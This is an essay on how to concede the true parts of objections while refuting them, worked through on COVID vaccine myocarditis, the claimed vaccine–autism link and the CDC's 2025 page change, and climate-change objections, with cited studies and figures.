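The materials for *The Empathetic Refutational Interview to tackle vaccine misconceptions* include an exchange between a fictional doctor and a man called Tom, who complains that the authorities now recommend vaccines for every minor illness. Before disagreeing, the doctor grants three things:

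- a feeling: "I can see why you wouldn't automatically trust that vaccines are necessary"
- a value: doctors don't want to overuse medicine
- a fact: diseases can sometimes seem mild

Only the fact bears on whether Tom is right. His distrust may be understandable whether or not the vaccines are necessary, and people can agree that medicine shouldn't be overused but disagree about whether these vaccines are an example of overuse. The fact gives Tom some support, so the doctor has to answer it. The doctor explains that nobody can know in advance how a disease will affect them.

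A concession can mislead readers when they can't tell what the writer is conceding. If a parent is worried about a vaccine, "your concerns are valid" could mean that the worry is understandable, that the parent cares about the right things, or that the vaccine is dangerous. "It makes sense to worry about your child's safety" concedes only that the worry is understandable. Writers should keep "you're right that" for facts they have checked.

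### Heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination

The Pfizer and Moderna vaccines caused myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, in a small number of people. Some objectors conclude that nobody should have taken them, but that follows only if this harm outweighs the harm the vaccines prevented. Readers need numbers to judge that, because "rare" could mean one person in a thousand or one in a million.

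*Myocarditis Cases Reported After mRNA-Based COVID-19 Vaccination in the US* (Oster et al., 2022) covers cases reported within a week of vaccination up to August 2021. Rates were highest in boys and young men after a second dose. For Pfizer's vaccine, they were 70.7 cases per million doses at ages 12 to 15, 105.9 (about 1 in 9,400) at 16 to 17, and 52.4 at 18 to 24. Rates in teenage girls were roughly a tenth of those in boys. These figures depend on people reporting cases, so they may be too low.

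*Risk of Myocarditis After Sequential Doses of COVID-19 Vaccine and SARS-CoV-2 Infection by Age and Sex* (Patone et al., 2022) compared vaccination with infection in England. The table gives its estimates of extra myocarditis cases per million people.

| | After a second dose of Moderna | After a positive test, before vaccination |
|---|---|---|
| Men under 40 | 97 | 16 |
| Women under 40 | 7 | 8 |

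A common reply to the objection is that infection is more likely than vaccination to inflame the heart. That was true of the English population as a whole, but on these figures it was false for men under 40 who took a second dose of Moderna. Even if that dose had prevented every infection among a million such men who would each otherwise have caught the virus once, it would have prevented 16 cases of myocarditis and caused 97.

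The general objection fails for a different reason. Myocarditis was only one of the harms at stake. In 2021 COVID-19 hospitalized far more people than vaccine myocarditis did, and it killed many of them, especially older people, for whom the vaccine's risk to the heart was lowest. But a narrower objection, that young men should avoid Moderna's vaccine if they could get another, was serious. Sweden and Finland stopped giving it to young men in October 2021. The case for doing so was less clear in the United States, where the reports showed little difference between the two brands in men aged 18 to 24.

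The figures also need a date, because both the benefit and the risk have changed since 2021. Most people now have some immunity, so another dose helps a healthy young man less than a dose did then. For the 2023–24 vaccines, American labels list the risk as about 27 cases per million doses in males aged 12 to 24.

A short answer about 2021 could read: "In England, a second dose of Moderna's vaccine inflamed the heart in about 1 in 10,000 men under 40. That was a reason for these men to prefer another vaccine, but not for older people to refuse vaccination, because COVID-19 was a much greater danger to them."

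### What affirming adds

The Communication Initiative's *The Empathetic Refutational Interview to Tackle Vaccine Misconceptions* summarises four online experiments with 2,545 people in the UK, most of them opposed to vaccination or undecided. In the first, which tested only the interview's opening step, asking people to explain their position in detail reduced their support for anti-vaccination arguments no more than asking them to list their reasons did.

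In the second and third experiments, people read either an affirming refutation or a reply in which the doctor only asserted that vaccines were safe and effective. They liked the affirming refutation much better. In the third experiment, their average support for it was 3.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, against 2.54 for the assertion. But affirmation was not the only difference between the replies, because only the refutation explained what was wrong with Tom's argument.

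The fourth experiment, with 700 people, added a reply that refuted Tom without affirming anything.

| Average rating | Assertion only | Refutation only | Affirming refutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for the reply (1 to 7) | 3.05 | 3.19 | 3.83 |
| How compelling it was (1 to 7) | 2.72 | 3.68 | 4.13 |
| Openness to hearing more (1 to 7) | 3.79 | 3.81 | 4.16 |
| Trust in the doctor (1 to 5) | 2.56 | 2.84 | 3.03 |

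Affirmation improved every rating, but only the gain in support was statistically significant, and the concession may not have caused it. The researchers deliberately made the plain refutation colder, and it began "That's not true", so people may have been reacting to its tone. The affirming reply also granted a feeling, a value and a fact together, so it's impossible to tell which of them helped.

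Affirmation also didn't clearly change people's views of vaccines. On a 7-point scale, acceptance rose by 0.13 points after the full interview, 0.09 after the version with a plain refutation, and 0.15 after people read only facts about vaccines.

In the second experiment, people who read the affirming refutation supported Tom's position about as much as those who read the bare assertion (3.45 against 3.42). This should reassure writers who fear that any concession will strengthen the objection, although the experiments only tested concessions that came with an answer.

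#### Trying it with patients

Fasce, Mustață and colleagues (2025), in *A field test of empathetic refutational and motivational interviewing*, tested the method in Romanian doctors' surgeries. Ten doctors trained in the ERI, ten in motivational interviewing, and ten had no training. Motivational interviewing also involves listening and affirming, but it aims to draw out a patient's own reasons for change and doesn't include refutation. The doctors then talked to 334 patients hesitant about the HPV or flu vaccine.

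Willingness to get vaccinated rose most among patients of the ERI doctors. But the doctors chose their own groups, and the ERI patients were the least willing at the start, so they had the most room to change. After the researchers adjusted for patients' starting points and differences between doctors, willingness averaged 6.24 in the ERI group and 5.46 in the untrained group. That difference was still significant, but the difference in attitudes to vaccines wasn't. The ERI group's 28% increase in vaccination appointments wasn't significant either, whereas the 34% increase with motivational interviewing was.

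These results are encouraging about sympathetic conversation in general, but they don't show that combining affirmation with refutation works better than affirmation alone. They are even weaker evidence about written answers, where nobody is listening to the reader.

#### Teaching it to professionals

Holford et al. also tested whether health professionals could learn the method from written examples. They randomly assigned 347 professionals and medical students in the UK and Finland to read conversations that used the ERI or conversations that gave only facts. Afterwards, everyone wrote replies to two anti-vaccination arguments.

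The odds that a reply contained an affirmation were 4.57 times higher in the ERI group, but the odds that it corrected the misconception were only 1.40 times higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The examples demonstrated both skills, but readers mainly learned to affirm. Anyone who teaches people, or instructs an AI system, to acknowledge what is reasonable in an objection should therefore check that the replies still refute the objection.

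Practice may help, but the evidence so far is limited. In *Piloting short empathetic refutational interview modules in clinical training*, Holford, Anderson and colleagues (2026) gave some trainees an hour of ERI training with role play and others an ordinary communication session of the same length. Both groups felt better prepared to answer misconceptions afterwards, with no significant difference between them.

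### When openness lowers acceptance

Conceding a real drawback can put people off something that would benefit them. In *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines*, Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021) showed more than 13,000 Americans and Danes either vague, reassuring messages or messages that openly described a vaccine's good or bad features. Openness about bad features could lower people's willingness to be vaccinated, but it raised their trust in health authorities. Vague reassurance didn't increase willingness, and it left people with less trust and more belief in conspiracy theories.

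A health official might still argue for leaving the drawback out. If disclosure makes some people refuse a vaccine, a few of them may die, while the gain in trust is harder to see. Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects* gives the usual answer, that authorities will need this trust when they ask people to get another dose or when the next health crisis comes. This prediction is reasonable, but an experiment that measures trust right after a message can't confirm it.

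A better reason for disclosure, which would hold even if openness did nothing for trust, is that some people who refuse after learning about a drawback have made a sound decision. A 20-year-old man who turned down Moderna's vaccine in 2021 and took another instead had understood the evidence. Withholding the risk from him would have increased acceptance of Moderna's vaccine by keeping him from a choice he was entitled to make.

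Other people will refuse because they overestimate the risk. The writer can help by giving the rate, the group it applies to and the risk of going without the vaccine. If some readers still decline, the honest writer has to accept that. How much detail the writer gives can depend on the decision. Someone choosing a vaccine for a teenage son needs the figures for boys, but someone asking how vaccines work doesn't need a list of side effects.

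Admitting drawbacks doesn't always make people less willing to accept a recommendation. *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (Kerr, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) compared a persuasive vaccination message from Britain's National Health Service with a balanced version that also gave side effects and uncertainties and corrected likely misunderstandings. Unvaccinated adults who read the balanced version were as willing to be vaccinated as those who read the original. On average they trusted the two messages about equally, but people who already doubted the vaccines trusted the balanced one more.

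Perhaps the drawbacks did less harm there because readers saw them beside the benefits, although the experiment tested all the changes together. In a second experiment, however, the persuasive message won more support for nuclear power even though readers rated it less trustworthy. A writer who judged messages only by how many people they win over would choose the one that readers had better reason to distrust.

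### Errors of concession

Writers who concede too little deny the true part of an objection or leave it out. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* describes a survey of 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. Almost 35% said that communication from scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. Of those, about 61% felt that important information had been missing, including information about harms. People aren't always good at explaining their own doubts, and some respondents may have been sceptical already. Still, an opponent could disprove the claim that "the vaccines are completely safe" with one confirmed case of myocarditis.

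People can also concede more than is true in order to seem fair. One doctor in the Romanian study, from the motivational interviewing group, had resolved never to contradict patients again, saying, "I always say: 'Yes, it's true'." This is a kind way to begin if the patient has said something true, but otherwise the doctor has confirmed a mistake and must then take it back.

Institutions can make the same error. LISAvienna, a life-science network in Vienna, describes an experiment that used two versions of a statement about vaccines and autism from the website of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. In the older version, the CDC said there was no link, and in the newer one it stressed uncertainty. Readers of the newer version were more worried about vaccine safety and less inclined to get vaccinated. According to the University of Copenhagen (2026),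 people who read a text stressing uncertainty also trusted the health authority behind it less. Petersen and colleagues found that admitting real drawbacks raised trust, but a writer shouldn't expect invented doubt to do the same.

A true concession can also mislead if it comes last. Compare two answers:

- "The rubella vaccine contains no fetal tissue, but manufacturers do use cells descended from an aborted fetus."
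- "Manufacturers do use cells descended from an aborted fetus, but the rubella vaccine contains no fetal tissue."

Although the facts are the same, the word "but" usually introduces the point the writer considers more important. The answer that ends with the aborted fetus sounds like a reluctant admission, and it leaves the reader to work out why the cells don't matter. A paragraph-long concession should end with the reason the objection's conclusion doesn't follow.

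## Worked case: vaccines and autism

The question "Do vaccines cause autism?" raises most of the difficulties covered so far. The usual objection is weak, but a much better version exists, and the CDC, the US public health agency, has presented it on its website since November 2025.

The objection is popular enough to need an answer even when nobody asks about it. KFF's *A CDC Website Change May Contribute to the Public’s Uncertainty* (2025) reports that 63% of American adults had heard the claim linking the MMR vaccine to autism. Fewer people believe it. International Business Times' *Most Americans Reject Vaccine-Autism Link, New Poll Finds* describes an August 2026 survey of 1,904 adults, in which 13% said childhood vaccines cause autism, 68% said they don't, and 19% weren't sure.

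### The two versions

In the popular version, parents notice signs of autism soon after their child is vaccinated and conclude that the vaccine was the cause. According to the CDC's *Autism and Vaccines* page, about half of surveyed parents of autistic children believe that vaccines played a role.

The strongest version, which the CDC sets out on the same page, doesn't depend on any child's story:

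1. Most research on vaccines and autism has concerned the MMR vaccine or thimerosal, a preservative that contains mercury.
2. Babies also receive other vaccines, including DTaP (against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough) and hepatitis B.
3. Official reviewers have said that the evidence on DTaP is too thin to accept or reject a causal link.
4. So nobody is entitled to say that vaccines do not cause autism.

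Many readers go further and conclude that vaccines probably do cause autism. The blogger Warrior Mom is more careful. In *The Vaccine–Autism Debate Has Officially Reopened at the Federal Level*, she writes that the reviewers' wording is "very different from saying the question has been definitively answered", and asks for better research.

### Why signs appear after a vaccination

Parents who report that signs of autism appeared after a vaccination are usually right about the order of events. These signs often become noticeable in a child's second year, and American children get their first MMR dose at 12 to 15 months. Autism Speaks' *Do vaccines cause autism?* acknowledges that the onset of symptoms can coincide with the vaccine schedule.

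Parents' accounts don't show that the signs would not have appeared then without the vaccine. Suppose a country has a million births a year, 3% of children are autistic, and half of their parents first notice signs during the second year. That makes 15,000 families. If the signs appear evenly across the year, about 1,250 of these families will notice them in the month after the MMR injection. Each family's experience is real, but it would be just as likely if the vaccine were harmless.

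To tell the two explanations apart, researchers have to compare children vaccinated at different ages. If MMR triggered autism, children vaccinated later should tend to be diagnosed later, and losses of speech or other skills should cluster after the injection. Taylor and colleagues checked this in 1999 in 498 autistic children in the UK. According to the CDC, the age at diagnosis was the same whether children had the vaccine before 18 months, after 18 months or never, and there was no such cluster.

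The 1998 *Lancet* paper that started the MMR scare offered little evidence beyond parents' accounts. In it, the British doctor Andrew Wakefield and his co-authors described 12 children with bowel and developmental problems. The parents of eight linked the onset to MMR. The study had no comparison group, and the team acknowledged that they had not proved an association. But Wakefield told a press conference that parents should have the choice of separate vaccines.

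*The Lancet* retracted the paper in 2010, after British regulators found that Wakefield had misdescribed how he recruited the children and whether he had ethical approval. He lost his licence the same year, and in 2011 the *BMJ* published evidence that he had altered the children's medical histories. News reports often combine these events. For example, Expansión's *El movimiento antivacunas en EU pasa de las teorías de la conspiración* (2026) gives falsified data as the reason for the retraction. The retraction removes a reason to believe in a link, but it doesn't show that there isn't one, and even an honest study of 12 children couldn't have settled the matter.

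### The evidence on MMR

The best test comes from Denmark, where national registers record children's vaccinations and diagnoses, so the results don't depend on what parents remember. Anders Hviid and colleagues (2019) followed 657,461 children born between 1999 and 2010. About 95% had the MMR vaccine, and 6,517 of the whole group were diagnosed with autism.

The researchers compared the rates with a hazard ratio, which would be 1 if vaccinated and unvaccinated children of the same age received diagnoses equally often. The ratio was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.02). *Cuidado con las afirmaciones falsas de los CDC sobre vacunas y autismo* (Rubio, 2026) points out that the vaccine didn't raise the risk even among children who had an autistic sibling.

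No study can prove that a risk is exactly zero, but this one limits how large it could be. Its best estimate is no increase. About 1% of the children had an autism diagnosis, so even the top of the range, a 2% relative increase, would mean only about one extra case per 5,000 vaccinated children.

An earlier Danish study, which the CDC once listed among its collaborations, followed more than 500,000 children and also found no association. The two studies share a country and some researchers, so together they are weaker evidence than two independent studies would be. Studies in other countries have found the same result. In NPR's *The CDC revives debunked 'link' between childhood vaccines and autism* (2025), the president of the American Academy of Pediatrics cites more than 40 high-quality studies of vaccines and autism from seven countries, covering over 5.6 million people.

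The CDC now objects that the MMR studies are all observational and so can't prove anything about causes. Observational studies do have this weakness, since vaccinated and unvaccinated families may differ in other ways. But if the vaccine caused much autism, autism should still be more common among vaccinated children, and researchers have repeatedly looked for that difference without finding it. The CDC also applies its standard unevenly. On the same page, it cites the increase in both autism diagnoses and infant vaccines since the 1980s as a reason for further study, although that is much weaker observational evidence than a comparison of individual children.

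### What the strongest version gets right

The premise about DTaP is true. In 2012 the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, called the evidence "inadequate to accept or reject" a causal relationship between autism and vaccines containing diphtheria, tetanus or whooping cough components. A federal update in 2021 found no new studies. Researchers have therefore not tested every childhood vaccine as thoroughly as MMR, and it is wrong to claim that they have.

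The gap is hard to close. Nearly all babies get these vaccines within months of birth, and the few who don't may also see doctors less often, which affects their chance of a diagnosis. A randomised trial would have to leave some babies unprotected against whooping cough.

A common reply is that the CDC is playing a rhetorical trick. Rubio compares its demand to asking scientists to prove that a person can't fly. The comparison works for MMR, where the only risk left to rule out is tiny, but it works less well for DTaP, because the reviewers complained that they had almost no usable studies.

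A better reply is that a shortage of studies isn't evidence of harm. "Inadequate to accept or reject" counts as much against the claim that DTaP causes autism as against the claim that it doesn't. Reviewers would have found the same shortage whether or not the vaccine was dangerous, so the likelihood ratio is about 1. To support a link, the objection needs some positive evidence, and the CDC offers very little:

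- One study found an association between DTaP and autism. It used a system for reporting suspected side effects and had no unvaccinated comparison group. People who already suspect a vaccine are more likely to file a report, so the suspicion helps to produce the data.
- One survey found that parents reported autism three times as often in children who had the hepatitis B vaccine in their first month as in those who had it later or not at all. This counts slightly in favour of a link. Federal reviewers examined it in 2014 and judged the evidence insufficient.
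- The CDC also points to a subgroup result in a Danish study of aluminium, discussed below.

Indirect evidence points the other way. Several infant vaccines once contained thimerosal, so research on it covers more than one product. Warrior Mom cites a 2013 paper that linked thimerosal in hepatitis B vaccines to autism, and asks independent researchers to repeat the analysis with larger datasets. But others had already been studying the question for years, and an older version of the CDC page lists nine studies since 2003 that the agency had funded or conducted, none of which found a link. The removal of thimerosal from children's vaccines also tested the link on a national scale. *While CDC changes messaging around vaccines, experts urge against skipping vaccines* (Watkins, 2025) cites the physician Mark Hicar, who says that these vaccines have had essentially no thimerosal for over 25 years,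 and that removing it made no difference to how many children developed autism.

Another study, from 2013, addressed the worry that children get too many vaccines. CDC researchers added up the antigens, the substances that provoke an immune response, in all the vaccines that children had received by age two. The CDC reported at the time that the total was the same for autistic children as for others. The study tested the combined load on the immune system, not each vaccine separately, but it included the infant vaccines. So the CDC's present statement that "no studies" support the safety of any of them with regard to autism is too strong.

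#### Aluminium

Some infant vaccines, including DTaP, contain small amounts of aluminium salts to strengthen the immune response. MMR doesn't, so studies of MMR can't show whether aluminium is harmful. In 2025 Andersson, Hviid and colleagues published a study of about 1.2 million Danish children born between 1997 and 2018. Vaccine products and schedules changed over those years, so the researchers could compare children who had received different amounts of aluminium by age two.

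For each additional milligram of aluminium, the hazard ratio for neurodevelopmental disorders, including autism, was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.90 to 0.97). Very few children had received no aluminium, so the study mainly compares higher doses with lower ones. The main analysis also stopped at age five, before some autistic children get a diagnosis. Still, the study is a large, direct test of the ingredient that people now blame most often, and it found no increase in risk with higher doses.

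The CDC acknowledges the main result but highlights a figure from the supplementary tables, a 67% higher risk of Asperger's syndrome per milligram among children born from 2007 onwards. The study covered 50 conditions. Even if aluminium had no effect on any of them, testing 50 at the usual 5% threshold would produce two or three "significant" results on average, and splitting the children into groups by year of birth creates more chances. One such result, chosen afterwards, is therefore little evidence of harm. A reader who treats the 67% as a real effect should also accept from the main result that aluminium protects children's brains, which hardly anyone believes.

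#### The verdict on each part

In a new review published in 2025, WHO concluded that the most rigorous studies do not support a causal link between autism and vaccines, with or without thimerosal. The review covered more than 30 studies from 2010 to 2025, according to *Questions About Vaccinations and Their Relationship to Autism* (2026), a column in the local newspaper Positively Naperville.

Studies have directly tested the claims that MMR and thimerosal cause autism, and the claims failed. Fewer studies have directly tested DTaP and some other infant vaccines, but there is no good evidence linking them to autism and some indirect evidence against a link. That is enough to answer "no" to a parent who asks whether vaccines cause autism, though a specialist may want the two conclusions kept separate. If a large study found more autism in children who had DTaP earlier, and a second team found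 the same thing elsewhere, that would be a reason to reconsider.

### Why diagnoses have risen

Autism diagnoses have increased sharply. Fox News' *HHS Secretary Kennedy backs off Tylenol-autism claim* cites CDC figures showing a rise from about 1 in 150 children in 2000 to 1 in 31 among those born in 2014. A writer who calls the increase a myth will lose the trust of any reader who has seen these figures.

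But diagnoses can rise without autism becoming more common. In 1994 American psychiatrists widened the definition of autism to include Asperger's syndrome. Paediatricians later began to screen all toddlers, and schools started offering help that required a diagnosis. Doctors now diagnose autism in children they would once have described as intellectually disabled, or merely odd. Researchers still disagree about whether these changes explain the whole rise. If they don't, something else has made autism more common, but many things besides vaccination have changed since the 1980s, including the average age of fathers, a known risk factor.

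### When an official body voices the objection

For years the CDC told parents that studies had found no link between vaccines and autism. It rewrote its page on the subject on 19 November 2025 and changed one footnote in July 2026.

| Version | What the key points told readers | Note on the heading "Vaccines do not cause autism" |
|---|---|---|
| Before 19 November 2025 | Studies have shown no link | None |
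| From 19 November 2025 | "Vaccines do not cause autism" isn't an evidence-based claim, because studies have not ruled out the possibility | The heading stays because of an agreement with the chair of the Senate health committee |
| From July 2026 (still there in September) | The same | Scientists have not identified the root causes of autism |

The chair was Bill Cassidy, a Republican senator and physician. He had voted to confirm Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime campaigner against vaccines, as health secretary after Kennedy promised to keep such statements on the site. The heading stayed, with an asterisk, but the text below it contradicts it.

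Cassidy called the new text wrong and irresponsible. Daniel Jernigan, who had resigned from the CDC that August, told reporters that Kennedy was moving to "decision-based evidence making", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which oversees the CDC, defended the change as reflecting "gold standard, evidence-based science", as Koda reported for CNN.

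The footnote changed while Cassidy was deciding whether to support a new CDC director. *Vote on CDC nominee clinched with change to CDC's website* (Owermohle, 2026) quotes him describing the change as a sign of good faith. Three days later, when an interviewer asked him whether the page was a good-faith attempt to stop misinformation, he replied, "It is not" (*It Looks Like Sen. Bill Cassidy Is Hurting Public Health Again*, Mother Jones, 2026).

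The new footnote is true but has little to do with vaccines. Detectives can clear a suspect who was in another country without knowing who committed the burglary. Similarly, researchers can show that MMR doesn't raise the risk of autism without knowing everything that does.

#### What the new wording did to readers

*CDC communication undermines trust in vaccines* (*Science*, April 2026) reports the experiment in which the CDC's new wording left readers more worried and less inclined to vaccinate. Nearly 3,000 Americans took part online, including a control group that read neither version. According to LISAvienna, people who read the new wording also thought side effects were more likely. CIDRAP's *Words matter* reports that the effect was similar across political affiliations.

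People gave these answers after a single reading, so the answers don't show how many children missed a vaccine. They also don't show whether the new wording is accurate. According to the University of Copenhagen, the researchers don't object to admitting uncertainty, but think it should be in proportion to the evidence as a whole. The CDC's text is out of proportion because it puts the least-studied vaccines first and presents the strong evidence on MMR mainly as something to criticise.

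An article that quotes the page's main sentence without comment shows readers much the same message that had these effects in the experiment. Adding an opposing quote from a paediatrician may not be enough, since Dixon and Clarke found that balanced articles on this subject made readers less certain.

### Reporting the position without borrowing its authority

The CDC's publication of this text is almost no evidence that vaccines cause autism, because the text would probably have appeared even if they don't. A health agency's change of position is normally worth taking seriously because it usually means that specialists have seen something new. In this case, Koda reports that Kennedy, who believed in a link long before he took office, directed the change. Former CDC leaders and current officials told reporters that career staff had no part in it.

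By August 2026, more than a year into its search for the causes of autism, Kennedy's department had produced no evidence that vaccines were among them, according to CBS News' *RFK Jr.'s quiet hunt for autism culprits stalls*.

Someone could fairly ask why writers cited the CDC when it denied a link but discount it now. Writers who relied only on the agency's name have no good answer. Relying on the studies in both cases avoids this problem, because the Danish results did not change when the CDC rewrote its page.

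The position itself is still news, and a reader who finds the page after hearing only that "health authorities agree" will feel misled. An accurate report should give the date of the change, state what the CDC claims and add the verdict in the same sentence:

- Misleading: "The CDC now says that vaccines may cause autism."
- Also misleading: "The CDC says that vaccines do not cause autism." The heading still reads that way, but the text beneath it rejects the statement.
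- Accurate: "Since November 2025 the CDC has said that studies have not ruled out a link, but it has no good evidence of one, and large studies of the MMR vaccine have found none."

Both Warrior Mom and Positively Naperville wrongly date the main change to July 2026, when only the footnote was new. The column also shows how an official statement can lead a careful writer into false balance. It correctly says that the CDC isn't claiming that vaccines cause autism, and it describes the research fairly. But it introduces the matter as having "two sides" and ends by saying that the causes of autism aren't completely understood, so the evidence against a link sounds like one opinion among others.

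### A model answer

Suppose that a parent asks an AI system, at the end of 2026, whether vaccines cause autism. The answer could read:

"No. Many parents suspect a link because signs of autism often appear around the age of vaccination, but in a British study, children who never had the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine got their diagnosis at the same age. A 1998 paper set off the scare, but it described only twelve children, and the journal later retracted it. A Danish study of about 657,000 children found autism no more common among those who had MMR. Researchers have studied some other vaccines less directly, but have found no good evidence that any vaccine causes autism. Diagnoses have risen, partly because doctors now recognise cases they once missed. Since November 2025 the CDC, the US health agency, has said that studies have not ruled out a link, but it offers no good evidence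 of one. Fear of autism isn't a good reason to delay a child's vaccines."

Each sentence has its own job:

1. "No" gives the verdict before anything else. "There is no evidence of a link" would be a worse opening, because a few poor studies do report one and a parent could find them.
2. The sentence about parents states the popular version, grants the timing and gives the observation that defeats it. It doesn't call anyone misinformed.
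3. The 1998 paper appears because many readers have heard of it. The number of children tells them why it was weak even before the retraction.
4. The Danish study supplies the main evidence. Its size and the comparison it made let a reader look it up and judge it.
5. "Less directly" concedes what is right in the strongest version. The sentence ends with the reason that the concession doesn't support a link.
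6. The rise in diagnoses is true, so the answer says so. "Partly" reflects the disagreement among researchers about how much of the rise better recognition explains.
7. The sentence about the CDC has a date because the page has changed twice and may change again. Anyone reusing the answer should check the page first.
8. The advice is there because a parent may be deciding about an appointment. For a student writing an essay, the answer could leave it out.

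## Worked case: human-caused climate change

Some popular objections to human-caused climate change fail, but researchers still disagree about how much warming to expect. A writer has to reject the failed objections and report this disagreement without making those objections look stronger.

### "Carbon dioxide rose after temperature"

Researchers drill cylinders of ice, called ice cores, out of the Antarctic ice sheet. The chemistry of the ice records past temperatures, and its bubbles hold ancient air. Some cores show that carbon dioxide (CO2) started to rise after the temperature did. Objectors conclude that warming raises CO2 and not the other way round, so CO2 can't be causing today's warming.

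Good research supports the lag. In 2003, Nicolas Caillon and colleagues studied Antarctic ice from the end of an ice age about 240,000 years ago. They found that CO2 rose 800 years after Antarctica began to warm, give or take 200 years.

Other researchers dispute how long such lags were, partly because the samples are hard to date. Air circulates through packed snow until bubbles close around it, 50 to 100 metres down, so the air in a bubble is younger than the surrounding ice. In the driest parts of Antarctica the gap is thousands of years, and an error in estimating it can create a false lag or hide a real one. Caillon's team avoided this problem by inferring the temperature from argon in the same bubbles. But in 2013 Frédéric Parrenin and colleagues found no significant lag at the end of the most recent ice age. In 2012 Jeremy Shakun and colleagues combined 80 temperature records from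 around the world and found that the global average temperature rose after CO2 during most of the same period, even though Antarctica had warmed first.

Answering the objection by saying that there was no lag would be a mistake, because the newer studies cover the end of only one ice age and the next core might show something different. The objection fails even if the lag was 800 years.

Slow changes in the Earth's orbit started the warming by giving northern summers more sunlight, which melted ice sheets. As the Southern Ocean warmed, it released CO2, which warmed the whole planet further. This took thousands of years, so most of the warming came after CO2 had begun to rise. Similarly, a person who sleeps badly may drink a lot of coffee the next day, which helps make the next night's sleep even worse.

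When something other than CO2 starts the warming, CO2 should lag behind temperature whether it adds to the warming or only responds to it. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and the lag gives no reason to doubt that CO2 warms the planet.

The lag also can't explain why CO2 is rising now. Warming oceans aren't the source this time, because they are absorbing CO2, which is making them less alkaline. People emit roughly twice as much CO2 each year as the atmosphere gains. Even some well-known critics of mainstream climate science accept that people are responsible for the rise. *A Critical Review of Impacts of Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (2025), which Christy, Curry and colleagues wrote for the US Department of Energy, states that human emissions are increasing the concentration of CO2 and that the gas has a warming influence.

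### "The climate has always changed"

The climate did change before people burned coal, as the ice ages show. But it follows that people aren't causing the present change only if whatever changed the climate before must be changing it now. Earlier natural causes don't rule out a human cause today, just as earlier natural floods don't rule out a flood from a burst dam.

Researchers have to check the possible natural causes to find out whether one is responsible this time. The orbital changes that ended ice ages are far too slow to be the cause. Large volcanic eruptions usually cool the planet for a year or two. The National Academies (2025), which advise the US government on science, concluded that no known natural driver, including the sun and volcanoes, can explain the observed changes.

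Some people who say that the climate has always changed accept that humans are warming the planet, but think this will do no harm because life survived earlier changes. Pointing to the source of the CO2 doesn't answer them. Life did survive the end of the last ice age, but the sea rose by about 120 metres, and there were no ports then to flood. Past changes also give reason for concern, because they show that fairly modest influences can alter the climate a great deal.

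### How much warming a doubling brings

Equilibrium climate sensitivity is the warming that would eventually follow if CO2 doubled from its pre-industrial level of 280 parts per million. Researchers have argued about its value for decades. In 1979 the Charney report, for the US National Academy of Sciences, estimated 3 °C, give or take 1.5 °C. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) kept roughly the same range until 2021, when it narrowed the range, relying heavily on a new assessment by Steven Sherwood and colleagues. Nicholas Lewis, an independent researcher, reworked Sherwood's analysis and got a lower estimate.

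| Estimate | Central value | Likely range (about a 66% chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Sherwood and colleagues, 2020 | 3.1 °C | 2.6 to 3.9 °C |
| IPCC, 2021 | 3 °C | 2.5 to 4.0 °C |
| Lewis, 2022 | 2.2 °C | 1.8 to 2.7 °C |

Doubling CO2 would by itself warm the planet by slightly more than 1 °C. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which is also a greenhouse gas, and melting snow and ice expose darker surfaces that absorb more sunlight. As Christy and colleagues explain, some simple estimates of these effects bring the total to around 2 °C. Higher estimates depend mainly on clouds, which are hard to predict because much of what happens in them is too small for climate models to represent directly.

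Past warming doesn't settle the question either. Burning fossil fuels releases CO2 and also aerosols, tiny particles that cool the planet. The same temperature record fits a high sensitivity if aerosols have offset much of the warming from CO2, and a low one if they have offset only a little. The pattern of warming across the Pacific matters too, because some regions lose heat to space more easily than others.

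Lewis argues that Sherwood's team made errors in method, used outdated inputs and relied on subjective starting assumptions. Sherwood has defended the work, and both sides were still publishing on the dispute in 2024 and 2025. *Addressing misconceptions about Climate Sensitivity research* (2025), a post on Curry's blog, points out that the IPCC adopted roughly the same range as Sherwood. So the two ranges in the table are not independent.

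Even so, the dispute leaves the cause of the warming alone. Temperature rises roughly with the logarithm of CO2, so the eventual warming from CO2 is:

sensitivity × log₂(concentration ÷ 280)

CO2 is now about one and a half times its pre-industrial level, and the base-2 logarithm of that ratio is about 0.58. A sensitivity of 1.8 °C, the bottom of Lewis's likely range, gives 1.1 °C of eventual warming from that CO2 alone, and a sensitivity of 4.0 °C gives 2.3 °C. According to the National Academies, all climate models project continued warming from further emissions, whatever their sensitivity.

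The evidence leaves the number uncertain, so reporting this range isn't false balance. A writer who said that doubling CO2 "will cause 3 °C of warming" would claim more than the IPCC does. But a writer can still create false balance when reporting an open question. Quoting Sherwood and Lewis as equals would hide that the IPCC, after reviewing the whole field, reached an estimate much closer to Sherwood's. Mentioning only the low estimate would also mislead, since James Hansen and colleagues argued in 2023 for a sensitivity of about 4.8 °C.

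### The Department of Energy's review

The review by Christy and colleagues appeared in July 2025. Energy Secretary Chris Wright had chosen its five authors: John Christy, Judith Curry, Steven Koonin, Ross McKitrick and Roy Spencer. They started in early April and had until 28 May to deliver a draft. They say nobody in government controlled what they wrote.

Wright's foreword says that the review "faithfully represents the state of climate science today". But the preface says that its authors chose topics that were "downplayed in, or absent from, recent assessment reports". That selection can be useful to specialists, who know what it leaves out. A reader who takes it as a summary of the field will think the evidence for dangerous warming is weaker than it is, even if every sentence in it is true.

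Many scientists thought many of the statements in the DOE report were untrue. Andrew Dessler and Robert Kopp edited a detailed reply, *Climate Experts' Review of the DOE Climate Working Group Report* (2025). According to Kaplan (2025), in *Pamela McElwee and Robert Kopp*, the reply had more than 85 authors and ran to 450 pages. Carbon Brief consulted dozens of climate scientists and counted at least 100 false or misleading statements in the DOE report.

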